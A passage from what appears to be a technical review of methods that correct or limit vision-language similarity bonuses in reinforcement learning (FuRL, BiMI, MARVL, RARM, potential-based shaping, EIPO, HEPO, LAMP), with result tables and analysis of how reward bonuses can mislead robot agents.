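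Further tests removed one part at a time. Results were consistently worse without retraining, and leaving out either kind of image pair made learning slower or less reliable. Without the helper, agents failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door. Agents with only the sparse reward opened the door in at least half of their runs, so on that task the retrained bonus without the helper was worse than no bonus.

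FuRL's advantage shrank when the goal moved from episode to episode. Average success rates were 49.8% for the sparse reward, 57.4% for Relay and 64.6% for FuRL. Most of the loss came from pushing the puck, where FuRL's success rate dropped from 80% to 6%. The agent had learned to shove the puck without grasping it, which is unreliable when the goal is far away because the puck can fall over and roll. The arm also sometimes hides the puck or the goal from the camera. FuRL opened a drawer in 84% of trials, against 40% for the sparse reward.

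No version solved the peg-insertion or puck-placing task. Without a success, FuRL can learn only from the goal image, which was not enough for either task.

### A one-time bonus above a threshold

Huang and colleagues changed how the program turns the score into a reward. Their method, BiMI (binary mutual information), gives a bonus only when the score reaches a threshold, and only once per instruction. The program then moves on to the next instruction.

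To set the threshold, the researchers score expert recordings paired with the correct instructions and aim for a value that at least 90% of the pairs reach. Their pseudocode instead takes the 90th percentile of the scores, which only about 10% of correct pairs would reach. The reported results fit the stated aim better, since the model accepted 95 to 98% of correct test pairs.

BiMI also reduces the bonus for instructions that the model accepts too often:

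bonus = max(b − p, 0)

Here b is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of time steps in the previous round of training in which the score for this instruction reached the threshold. If "climb up the left ladder" reached it in 2% of steps, a match earns a bonus of 0.98. If it reached the threshold in 60% of steps, most of those matches must be wrong, and the bonus drops to 0.40. The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, since a signal that appears whatever the agent does reveals nothing about whether it followed the instruction.

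The one-time bonus limits how much an agent can earn from a false positive. Under the older rule, an agent could collect up to 2.0 per instruction by staying in a high-scoring place, whereas BiMI gives at most 1. But a false positive still moves the program to the next instruction too early. A threshold that accepts at least 90% of correct pairs limits misses but does not bound the rate of false positives, which Huang and colleagues consider the worse error.

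The BiMI trials used the same three games as the raw-score trials, with and without the novelty bonus DEIR. "Binary" in the table means the one-time bonus without the reduction for frequent signals.

| Added to the task reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO alone) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, raw | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
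| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, raw | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, binary | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved on the raw score by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. However, the raw score did worse than no bonus in all three games. Compared with PPO alone, BiMI clearly helped only in MiniGrid. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the gains were smaller than the spread between runs, and in Crafter both versions scored far below PPO alone.

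DEIR alone is the right comparison for an agent that already has a novelty bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, adding BiMI to DEIR raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 with Pixl2R and 0.279 with ELLM-. If the score covers all 97 instructions, this is equivalent to completing about five of them every time instead of 3.4. The gain is clear, but the agent still completes only a small part of the game. The researchers suggest that BiMI's rare rewards give the agent fixed points to aim for, while DEIR keeps it exploring between them. Agents also received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs and learned to grab the first room's key more often.

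In MiniGrid, the combinations scored 57.7 and 56.2, against 55.5 for DEIR alone, but these differences are within the spread between runs (2.2 and 6.2). In Crafter, the combinations scored 11.0 and 13.1, well below DEIR's 19.7. The fixed list of instructions probably explains much of this gap, as it did for the raw score. Reducing the bonus for frequent signals made things worse, because a player has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive.

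### Measuring progress toward a goal image

MARVL (Zhou et al., 2026) corrects the score without using the agent's successes. Each of its four parts targets a different weakness of the raw score.

To make the score depend less on camera position, the researchers first fine-tune CLIP on 500 images of random robot movements, with each scene rendered from several angles. One network encodes what is in the scene and another encodes the camera view. They train a decoder to draw a scene from a given angle, using the scene code from a picture of that scene at another angle and the view code from a picture of a different scene at the given angle. The decoder can do this well only if the scene code contains the positions of the arm and the objects, and the view code contains the angle. Another loss keeps the scene code close to the matching instruction. After training, they keep only the scene network.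 The fine-tuning takes about two hours, and the same network is used for all tasks.

MARVL also divides each task into stages, such as reaching the button and pressing it, each with its own short text and goal image. The program moves to the next stage when the current image's embedding is almost identical to the goal image's.

Within a stage, MARVL removes most of the changes in the image that don't lead toward the goal. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of the stage's goal image and the starting image. The current image's embedding can then be written as

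e = e_start + c·d + n

where c measures how far the image has moved toward the goal image, and n is the part of the change at right angles to d. MARVL replaces n with 0.2n and leaves the rest unchanged. If a shadow or an arm movement unrelated to the goal adds 0.5 to the length of n, only 0.1 remains. The method treats the text embedding similarly, using the difference between a phrase such as "robot press button" and the neutral "robot arm". The score is the cosine similarity between the two results.

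Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the score rise with progress, but the proof assumes that c rises with progress and that the image and text directions agree well enough. The first assumption can fail. When Fu and colleagues' gripper stopped at the open-door position with the door still shut, the image probably had a high c, because much of the difference between the start and goal images comes from the arm. Using stages would help here, because an intermediate goal image could show the gripper on the handle.

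Finally, MARVL filters out low scores. The program records scores during the first 10,000 steps, while the arm moves at random, and sets a threshold θ at their 97th percentile. It then computes

bonus = ρ / (1 + exp[−100(s − θ)])

With ρ = 0.05, moving from 0.02 below the threshold to 0.02 above it raises the reward from 0.006 to 0.044. The filter makes real progress stand out, but it also increases the reward for a false high score. A hovering gripper with a raw score of 0.30 earns 0.015 per step without the filter and could earn nearly 0.05 with it.

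On eight Meta-World tasks with five runs each, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than FuRL, Relay and the raw LIV score. It matched Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on the button-pressing and window-closing tasks, and outperformed it on the puck-pushing and door-opening tasks. The MARVL agents had no helper, so a sufficiently corrected score can apparently guide exploration by itself.

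Removing the camera fine-tuning consistently made results worse. On Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot, MARVL still succeeded often without new fine-tuning, while the version with ordinary CLIP did much worse. In the main tests, leaving out the stages or the projection onto d slowed learning but didn't lower the final success rate. In a separate test on opening a drawer, removing the projection also lowered the final success rate.

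The instruction's contribution is less clear. The number c already measures progress from the start image to the goal image without using any text. Zhou and colleagues did not test c alone as a bonus, so part of MARVL's success may come from comparing images with images.

### Rewarding only confident progress

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text instruction with a video of one successful run. Its reward model compares the robot's recent camera images with that video. The study is still relevant here because it tests whether a plain similarity reward improves when the program rewards only reliable signs of progress.

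The model compares five-frame clips. It learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. It was trained to match clips from the same part of a video, but not to match them with clips from elsewhere in the video, clips from other videos or reversed clips. Training on reversed clips could help with a weakness that Huang and colleagues found in CLIP.

During reinforcement learning, the program works as follows:

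1. It compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match.
2. It checks whether the match is strong enough. Each demonstration clip has its own threshold, set slightly below the highest score it gets when compared with the demonstration itself.
3. If the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match in the episode, the robot earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing.

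A robot that stays in one place therefore stops earning rewards. As in the Minecraft rule, however, the robot can still exploit the reward by passing through five clips one at a time, which earns five rewards, instead of jumping straight to the fifth, which earns one.

Yang and colleagues tested RARM on four Meta-World tasks and five longer tasks from LIBERO-10, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. They added each learned reward to a success signal and trained for a million steps with five seeds. RARM did better overall than a plain similarity reward, which used the strength of the best match at every step. It also did better than RoboCLIP, a 2023 method that scores a whole run by the similarity of its video embedding to that of a reference. RoboCLIP did especially poorly on the long tasks.

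The simulated trials don't include agents trained on the success signal alone, so they cannot show whether the plain similarity reward helped or hurt. Training episodes for the LIBERO agents could also start partway through a demonstration, which makes success by chance much more likely than in an ordinary sparse-reward task.

Tests on a real two-armed robot do include a success-only condition. The robot began with a pretrained policy and practised each task for 90 runs. The table gives successes in 30 test runs. RoboMeter is a vision-language model that estimates progress.

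| Task | Before practice | Success reward only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The gain was largest for folding the shirt, which has three stages that the robot almost never completed by chance. RoboMeter did worse than the success reward alone on the handover, so a dense reward from a modern model can still slow learning.

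In simulation, agents learned less well when Yang and colleagues removed the thresholds or made them too strict. In a comparison of two recorded shirt-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one with the thresholds, but almost twice as much without them. This is only one pair of recordings, but it shows how a few wrong matches can make a failure score higher than a success.

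### What the corrections need

The original appeal of a similarity bonus was that a sentence is easy to write. All four methods give up part of that advantage.

| Method | Needed besides the task reward and instruction |
|---|---|
| FuRL | Successes during training, and a goal image in the full version |
| BiMI | Expert recordings with matching instructions |
| MARVL | Images from several camera positions, and a goal image for each stage |
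| RARM | One successful demonstration (replaces the instruction) |

FuRL without a goal image comes closest to using text alone, since it needs only the instruction and the task reward. It learned to press the button and push the puck, which agents trained on only the sparse reward never did. But its correction starts only after a success, so it cannot help on the hardest tasks unless the helper succeeds by chance.

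BiMI needs the most preparation. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues labelled the expert play by hand. Someone with recordings of experts completing the task could also train an agent to imitate them, but the researchers did not compare BiMI with imitation learning.

A demonstration is a smaller burden, but it contains far more information than a sentence because it shows an entire route to the goal. RARM's success therefore provides little evidence about whether text can guide exploration.

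In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) use known features of the task to correct the score, without successes, goal images or demonstrations. For a pole balanced on a cart, for example, a mirror image should score the same as the original, while an upside-down image should score differently. On four tasks, this brought the score closer to the true reward. However, they used the score as the only reward, and they first trained the scoring model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. Their results therefore don't show whether the method would improve an untrained score added to a sparse reward.

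Image and video generators may reduce the need for hand-collected material. Zhou and colleagues used one AI model to divide the instruction into stages and another to generate the goal images. On the button task, agents learned faster with these images than with images from the simulator, though results varied more between runs. Yang and colleagues generated a demonstration video from a starting image and an instruction. Agents trained with it learned to pull a mug from a coffee machine about as well as those trained with a real recording. In both cases, a person supplies only text, and the program compares images with images. This fits Cui and colleagues' early finding that goal photographs worked far better than written goals.

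## Trials that limit the bonus's influence on the final policy

Even a corrected similarity score makes mistakes, so some researchers limit how much those mistakes can affect the final policy. They use the score as a potential for reward shaping, cap the total bonus, use a separate model to determine success, or reduce the bonus weight during training. In robot trials, agents usually learned faster with potential-based shaping than with the sparse task reward alone, and shaping was safer than adding the same kind of reward directly. However, most of these trials use newer vision-language models that compare images or estimate progress, and the evidence on adjusting the bonus weight comes from novelty bonuses and hand-written rewards.

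### A potential learned from image comparisons

Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses a vision-language model's written judgments and never computes a cosine similarity. It works as follows:

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent explores without guidance while the program stores camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs of stored images. For each pair, the model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
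3. A small network f learns to give each image a number that fits these answers. It treats the probability that image a beats image b as exp(f(a)) / [exp(f(a)) + exp(f(b))].
4. The potential of a state is Φ = 0.9 · σ(f), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Final states have a potential of 0.
5. The agent trains with SAC on the sparse reward plus the usual shaping reward.

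If f is 0 for a closed window and 1 for a half-open one, the potentials are 0.45 and 0.66. Opening the window halfway then earns 0.99 × 0.66 − 0.45, or about 0.20. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the reward of 1 for success, so reaching the goal always earns a positive reward.

A run of a million steps needs only about 5,000 judgments. The researchers used two small open models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion for Franka Kitchen. Each fits on one graphics card. They argue that shaping makes small models acceptable despite their errors.

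They tested the method on seven tasks with five runs each. They compared it with training on the sparse reward alone and with training on the sparse reward plus a reward from RL-VLM-F, added directly. RL-VLM-F is a 2024 method that learns from the same kind of image comparisons.

| Task | Correct labels | With shaping | With the reward added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar to shaping |
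| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | Faster than sparse reward | Worse policies |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster than sparse reward | Worse policies |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than sparse reward | Worse policies |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar to shaping |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Below sparse reward |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than sparse reward | Below sparse reward |

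On the button and window tasks, every run with shaping approached the best policy within about 200,000 steps. On the button task, shaping outperformed Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen. With the sparse reward alone, runs that found the goal by chance learned quickly, but many runs never found it.

The window result looks odd because the labels were right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The explanation is probably Ovis2's strong bias towards whichever image comes second. In the accuracy test, which used all 10,000 ordered pairs from 100 images, the model chose the second image 9,361 times on the window task. During training the pairs come in random order, so this bias cancels out on average.

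The model's accuracy when it chose the first image matches the results much better than its overall accuracy does. Always choosing the second image would be right 49.5% of the time, so the reported counts imply that about nine in ten of the model's 639 first-image choices on the window task were correct. By the same calculation, about three in four were correct on the button task, but fewer than half on the door and drawer tasks.

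As in the flipped-label experiment, the agents with shaping had a smaller store of past experience than the sparse-reward agents, which may explain part of their advantage. The comparison between the agents with shaping and those with the directly added reward is cleaner because both groups had the same smaller store.

Müller and Kudenko blame labelling errors for the worse policies under the direct reward. The learned reward is unlikely to have outweighed the task reward, because success in these tasks gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step and the listed settings keep the learned reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has finished therefore receives more reward per step than one waiting in any unfinished pose. The agents more likely got stuck before discovering the reward for finishing, as Fu and colleagues' gripper did beside the door handle. Shaping would then have helped by removing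 the reward for staying put.

Five judgments per batch gave the worst results on the four Meta-World tasks, while 10, 20 and 40 worked about equally well. A loss function designed for noisy labels made no clear difference.

### Image-text similarity as the potential

In *PixL2R*, Goyal and colleagues used a trained video-text score, which lies between −1 and 1, as the potential. In the version trained only to separate matches from mismatches, the potential is the model's probability of a match minus its probability of a mismatch. The state includes every frame since the start of the episode, so a score for a whole video is still a function of the state. Their method outperformed the sparse reward alone, which shows that a language-based potential can help, at least with a model trained on the same tasks.

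*Reward-Zero* (2026) describes a potential that is based on two texts rather than an image and a text. A language model describes the current scene in detail, and the potential is based on the cosine similarity between the embeddings of that description and the goal description. The score can reflect a detail such as contact with a door handle only if the scene description mentions it.

No published trial seems to have compared using CLIP's image-text score as a potential with adding the same score directly to the reward. The change would matter most for an agent that stops beside the door handle. With a score of 0.30 and a weight of 0.05, the raw bonus adds 0.015 to the reward for every step the agent waits there. If the weighted score is used as the potential, each step of waiting subtracts 0.00015. But the agent would still have to learn how to open the door by exploring.

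### Robots with a learned progress estimate

Tan and colleagues tested shaping on much larger robot policies. Their reward model learned from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. It compares two moments in a task, each seen from several cameras, and estimates the change in progress between them. A gain is measured as a share of the distance still to go, and a loss as a share of the distance already covered, which keeps the running estimate between 0 and 1. For example, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and falling from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.3/0.6 = −0.5.

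Small errors can still add up over many steps, so the program averages three estimates and uses the result as the potential. One estimate is built up step by step, one is measured from the starting image, and one is measured from the goal image. Before training on a new task, the researchers also fine-tune the model on one human demonstration.

The trials covered ten simulated tasks and eight on real robots. The table gives success rates and the number of practice episodes each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

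| Training | Simulation | Episodes | Real robots | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Sparse reward | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Shaped progress reward | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, shaping hardly changed the final success rate but reduced the number of episodes by 29%, as one would expect from a method that speeds up learning without changing the goal. The sparse reward already worked well there, so the success rate had little room to improve.

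The gain on real robots is much larger, but it is harder to attribute to shaping because the two methods may have differed in more than their rewards. The sparse-reward baseline was ConRFT, a published method for fine-tuning robot policies, while Robo-Dopamine used the Cal-QL learning algorithm and allowed a person to intervene.

On three of the real tasks, Tan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the correct shaping with the plain change in progress hurt performance most, as the theory suggests. Without fine-tuning on the demonstration, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones in unfamiliar situations. Using only one of the three progress estimates lowered it to between 62.5% and 70.0%. With correct shaping, such errors don't change which policy is best, but they still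 greatly reduce success in a real training run.

Shaping also cannot correct the model's mistakes about when the robot has succeeded. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, including 60 that ended with the task partly finished, the model classified 167 correctly using several cameras and 151 using only one.

### Keeping the total bonus small

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a progress score directly as a bonus but limit how much it can add to the reward in one episode. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model on about 27,000 successful and failed robot runs, many of them simulated failures such as collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects. The model scores each moment between 0 and 1.

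The robot carries out its actions in groups of five, and the program computes one score per group. The reward is

r = r_task + (5 / T_max) · r_model

where T_max is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If T_max is 500, the robot receives at most 100 scores, each worth no more than 0.01. The bonuses for an entire episode therefore add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success.

This limit makes the bonus much less likely to dominate the task reward. Suppose a robot has half the episode left and can either wait at a score of 0.9 or finish the task immediately. Ignoring discounting, waiting earns another 0.45 and finishing earns 1. But if a failed attempt would leave the robot at a score of 0 for the rest of the episode, trying is better than waiting only when the chance of success is above 45%. With the task reward alone, even a 10% chance would be better than waiting.

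Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a large robot policy, on LIBERO with PPO. They tested each saved version of the policy in 500 trials and describe the result as "competitive or improved" compared with the sparse reward alone. The simulated evidence shows that a capped score can be harmless, but it is weaker evidence that the score consistently helps.

On a real robot, policies trained with the score stacked cups in 8 of 10 tests, compared with 6 of 10 for policies trained without it. They put a ball in a basket in 7 of 10 tests, compared with 4 of 10. Across both tasks, that is 15 successes out of 20 with the score and 10 out of 20 without it. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five.

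The real robot also used a different formula, without the cap. Each group of actions earned −1 plus the score until the robot succeeded, and the last group earned only the score. Waiting can never earn a positive reward under this rule, but a high score reduces the penalty for each wait, from 1 to 0.1 at a score of 0.9.

Even with a step penalty, the bonus can dominate the task reward, because reducing the penalty for waiting can discourage a risky last move. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that a failed attempt leaves the robot permanently at a score of 0.2. Waiting forever incurs a total discounted penalty of 10, while failure incurs 80 and success earns a reward of 1. The attempt is then worth making only if it succeeds at least 86% of the time.

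### A separate model decides success

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLMeg, a method that uses an image-similarity bonus to guide exploration and a vision-language model to judge success. VLMeg uses no reward from the environment. It resembles adding a similarity bonus to a sparse reward, except that the vision-language model supplies the sparse reward and the bonus measures similarity between images rather than between images and text.

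At the start of each episode, a video generator fine-tuned on three to five expert videos produces a video of the task being completed from the current starting position. As the robot moves, the program compares the robot's camera images with this video. It gives one bonus when the images become more similar to the next target frame, and another when they closely match a frame later in the video than any matched before.

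An episode goes to the judge, GPT-5.5, only if at least one camera image has a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the end of the generated video. The judge receives the best-matching image, the starting image, and the generated image of the finished task. If it classifies the episode as a success, the program adds 10 to the reward for every step of the episode.

The choice of image matters because the judge's verdicts depend heavily on the arm's position. On a faucet task, GPT-5.5 judged all 20 images correctly when the arm was close to its position in the expert video, but recognized only two of ten successes when the arm was elsewhere.

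Liu and colleagues trained agents from scratch on 12 Meta-World tasks, and VLMeg outperformed five rewards based on other vision-language models. One of the five was Robo-Dopamine's progress model, but the agents received its estimates directly, without a separate success reward or potential-based shaping. The result therefore does not show how Robo-Dopamine's full method would perform when agents are trained from scratch.

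More relevant to the similarity bonus are the tests in which they removed one part at a time:

- Without the judge, agents explored efficiently but could earn high rewards by copying the arm's movements without moving the object.
- Without the visual bonus, the judge's success reward was too rare for efficient learning.
- Without the selection step, the judge received the last image of every episode, and agents learned less well even though it made more judgments.

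These results support the basic idea of a similarity bonus, since a visual score too inaccurate to define success still helped agents succeed. However, the score compares images with a generated video of the whole task, which contains far more information than an instruction. Also, no trial used the environment's true success reward, so the results do not show how much the judge's errors reduced performance.

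VLMeg keeps the visual bonus in the reward throughout training, and the bonus can still dominate. When the researchers lowered the success reward from 10 to 1, agents learned poorly on the faucet-opening task and more slowly on a plate-sliding task. A success reward of 50 worked well for the faucet but was unstable for the plate. The researchers used 10 for all tasks, but the results show that VLMeg still depends on a suitable weight for the success reward.

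The second kind of bonus also favours a slow route through the video. Before scaling, the bonus equals the number of the matched frame, so an agent that matches frames 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in turn earns 300, while one that jumps straight to frame 100 earns 100. The success reward does not counteract this, because every step of a successful episode receives it, whether the robot finishes early or late.

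### Reducing the weight during training

An agent needs the bonus most before it can solve the task, so a simple way to keep the bonus from dominating the task reward is to lower its weight over time. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone.

The timing is hard to choose. For the hovering gripper, waiting is better than finishing as long as ρ is above 0.033. If ρ starts at 0.1 and falls linearly to zero over a million steps, it stays above this threshold for the first 667,000, which leaves the agent 333,000 steps to learn a different policy. A faster schedule leaves more time, but the guidance may end before the agent's first success.

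The main evidence comes from trials of novelty bonuses. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 61 Atari games with RND, the novelty bonus that Huang and colleagues also used in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Across all games, a run with RND at a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of beating a run with the task reward alone, so on average the bonus gave no advantage. It helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurt performance in *James Bond*.

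Steadily lowering the bonus's weight worked better than keeping it fixed, but no single schedule suits every game. In some games, such as *Carnival*, agents benefited from more exploration late in training. The researchers also tried several fixed weights on a smaller set of games, and none worked consistently.

### Letting task performance set the weight

Chen and colleagues' own method, EIPO, adjusts the balance automatically. It searches for the policy with the highest total reward among those that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Since nobody knows that policy in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard.

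The agent's reward becomes

r = (1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

where α is at least 0. If the agent earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the program raises α, and if it earns more, the program lowers α. For the hovering gripper with ρ = 0.05, waiting forever is worth 1.5 and finishing is worth 1 + α. Finishing becomes the better choice once α exceeds 0.5.

The effect is easiest to see in a small maze with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Red dots appear in new places in the corridor every episode, so the corridor stays novel. Agents with ordinary RND explored the corridor and did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO slightly outperformed both, and α rose once the agent had found the task reward.

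On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and a 0.59 probability of beating the bonus with a falling weight. In the games where RND was already useful, EIPO scored about as well as the bonus with a fixed weight, so it kept the bonus's benefit in those games while avoiding its harm in others.

When a task-only policy has learned almost nothing, keeping the agent close to it removes most of the exploration that the bonus is supposed to produce. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalizes the agent for behaving differently from a task-only policy. In the games where RND helped, that method's average score was 1.54 on a scale based on PPO's scores, compared with 436 for EIPO.

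EIPO has a related weakness when success is very rare. Before the first success, neither policy earns any task reward, so comparing them gives no basis for adjusting α. An agent stuck beside a door handle would stay there at first, but the two policies take turns acting, so the task-only policy could free the arm by chance, much as FuRL's second agent does.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) introduces HEPO, which instead requires the agent to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the added reward. In tests with hand-written dense rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO beat training on those rewards alone with a probability of 62%.

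HEPO also performed well with poorly written rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded movement away from it. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's expert-written reward, HEPO scored 0.94 across the twelve rewards. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44.

The choice between HEPO's and EIPO's standards would matter for a raw similarity bonus. Fu and colleagues' agents trained with only the similarity score solved none of ten tasks, so any policy would have met HEPO's requirement. The task-only agents solved 37%, so EIPO's standard would have been far more demanding. There is no evidence on how either method performs with image-text scores. Novelty bonuses also tend to shrink as states become familiar, while a similarity bonus does not.

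### Guarantees and learning speed

Only some of these methods remove dominance in theory:

| Method | Can the added reward make a worse policy best for the task look best? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | No, if the success signal is correct and final states have a potential of 0 | May not speed up learning |
| Weight that falls to zero | No, once the weight is zero | Guidance may end too early |
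| EIPO | No, if its constraint holds exactly | Trains a second policy and only approximates the constraint |
| HEPO | Yes, within its constraint | Trains a second policy |
| DenseReward's capped score | Yes, but less easily | A small bonus gives weaker guidance |
| VLMeg's large success reward | Yes, but less easily | Too large a weight can make training unstable |

Lee and colleagues found that potential-based shaping, which has the strongest guarantee, did no better than the task reward alone on their 29 tasks. It scored 0.00 with the students' rewards. They conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee does not cover learning speed.

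Their test was also a hard one for shaping, because they used each hand-written reward directly as the potential. Such rewards can include penalties for the robot's actions, for example, and need not stay below the reward for success. Müller and Kudenko trained their potential to rank states by closeness to the goal and then limited its size. Their better results suggest that the choice of potential matters a great deal, though the two trials also used different tasks and learning algorithms.

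EIPO's guarantee also has a practical drawback. In a test of HEPO on three tasks, Lee and colleagues compared two ways of collecting episodes: alternating between the two policies, as EIPO does, and collecting half from each policy in every round. Alternating led to worse performance, probably because each policy then had to learn from behaviour too unlike its own. On the 29 tasks, EIPO outperformed training on the task reward alone but not training on the hand-written reward alone. Matching the task-only policy does not ensure good performance when that policy is very poor.

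## Pretraining on similarity before the task reward

Researchers can also use a similarity score only during pretraining, before the agent trains on the task reward. In LAMP, the main study of this approach, robot arms pretrained this way learned new tasks faster than arms without pretraining. However, the task reward was detailed and hand-written, and it is unclear how much the meaning of the instructions contributed to this improvement. The few tests with a sparse task reward used related pretraining rewards, and their results depended heavily on what the agent kept from pretraining.

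### The case for pretraining only

Adeniji and colleagues argue that scores too noisy to teach a task reliably may still be good enough for pretraining. A pretraining agent only needs to practise behaviour that could be useful later, such as reaching for objects and moving them, without having to finish any particular task. A novelty bonus produces varied behaviour, but much of it may be useless, like waving the arm through empty space. A score based on text should draw the arm toward the objects the text names.

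Vision-language models also make the reward easy to vary, because each new instruction defines a new reward. An agent that receives the score for a single instruction can settle into a pose that the model scores too highly. If the instruction changes from episode to episode, the same pose is less likely to score well every time.

Removing the similarity score before task training also prevents it from dominating the task reward. The gripper may continue to hover beside the handle, but this could even be useful. Suppose pretraining raises the chance of success from one in 10,000 episodes to one in 200. The chance of no success in 1,000 episodes then falls from about 90% to less than 1%.

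### How LAMP works

Before pretraining, the researchers used ChatGPT to write instruction templates and synonyms for object names. Some templates are commands and others describe a finished action. Some mention a person's hand and others a robot arm, because the scoring model, R3M, learned from videos of people. Each pretraining episode then goes as follows:

1. The program picks one of 96 versions of a simulated scene, with textures from first-person videos on the table, walls and floor. About one time in five, it uses the simulator's standard textures instead.
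2. It places everyday objects in the scene, chooses one of them, and puts a synonym for it into a random template.
3. The policy receives the embedding of this instruction together with the camera images, and controls the arm for the whole episode.
4. R3M scores each step against the instruction.
5. Plan2Explore, a method for seeking novelty, adds a bonus. It trains several networks to predict what will happen next and gives a larger bonus where their predictions disagree, which usually means that the agent has little experience of the situation.
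6. The learning algorithm updates the policy with the combined reward.

The combined reward is

r = 0.9 · r_novelty + 0.1 · r_R3M

Each part's influence on the combined reward depends on how much that part varies as well as on its weight. If the novelty bonus varied by 0.01 and the R3M score by 0.5, the R3M score would still account for most of the differences in reward between steps.

For a new task, the researchers choose one instruction that roughly describes it and keep that instruction fixed while the agent trains on the task reward. The fine-tuning command that Adeniji and colleagues published with their code sets the weight of the novelty bonus to zero. Fine-tuning updates almost the whole agent, but it changes only the last layer of the network that estimates returns, to keep training stable.

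LAMP uses Masked World Models, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of the environment and trains the policy with it. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Adeniji and colleagues explain that PPO, SAC and a third common algorithm could not reliably solve all the test tasks, even with hand-written rewards.

### Results with a hand-written task reward

The researchers tested LAMP on RLBench tasks such as picking up a cup, pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan, with three seeds per task. LAMP consistently learned faster than an agent trained from scratch, and did as well as or better than an agent pretrained only with Plan2Explore's novelty-seeking reward. The Plan2Explore agent also beat training from scratch on most tasks. Much of LAMP's advantage over training from scratch could therefore come from novelty-seeking, with the similarity score contributing less, and less consistently.

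The novelty bonus RND was weaker than Plan2Explore on the cup and button tasks but stronger on the saucepan task, where LAMP beat both.

Adeniji and colleagues kept the test tasks out of pretraining, so the agents transferred what they had learned to new objects. But the comparison with training from scratch leaves out the time spent on pretraining. In the revised version, pretraining lasts 300,000 steps and takes 60 to 72 hours, while 100,000 steps of fine-tuning take 16 to 19 hours. For a single task, it might be better to train on that task for all 400,000 steps. Pretraining makes more sense when many tasks can share it.

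LAMP also does not directly test the sparse setting. It fine-tunes with a hand-written shaped reward that uses the simulator's true state and guides even an untrained arm. Pretraining might help more with a sparse reward, since an untrained arm might never lift the lid. It might also help less, because the agent could lose its pretrained behaviour before its first success.

One of LAMP's refinements would be especially hard to use with a sparse reward. For the task of putting a phone on its base, the researchers tried ten instructions on the pretrained agent and started fine-tuning with the one that produced the highest return, which improved the result. If the agent had been rewarded only for success, it would probably have earned nothing with any of the ten, and the researchers would have had no basis for choosing one.

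### Instructions and Shakespeare

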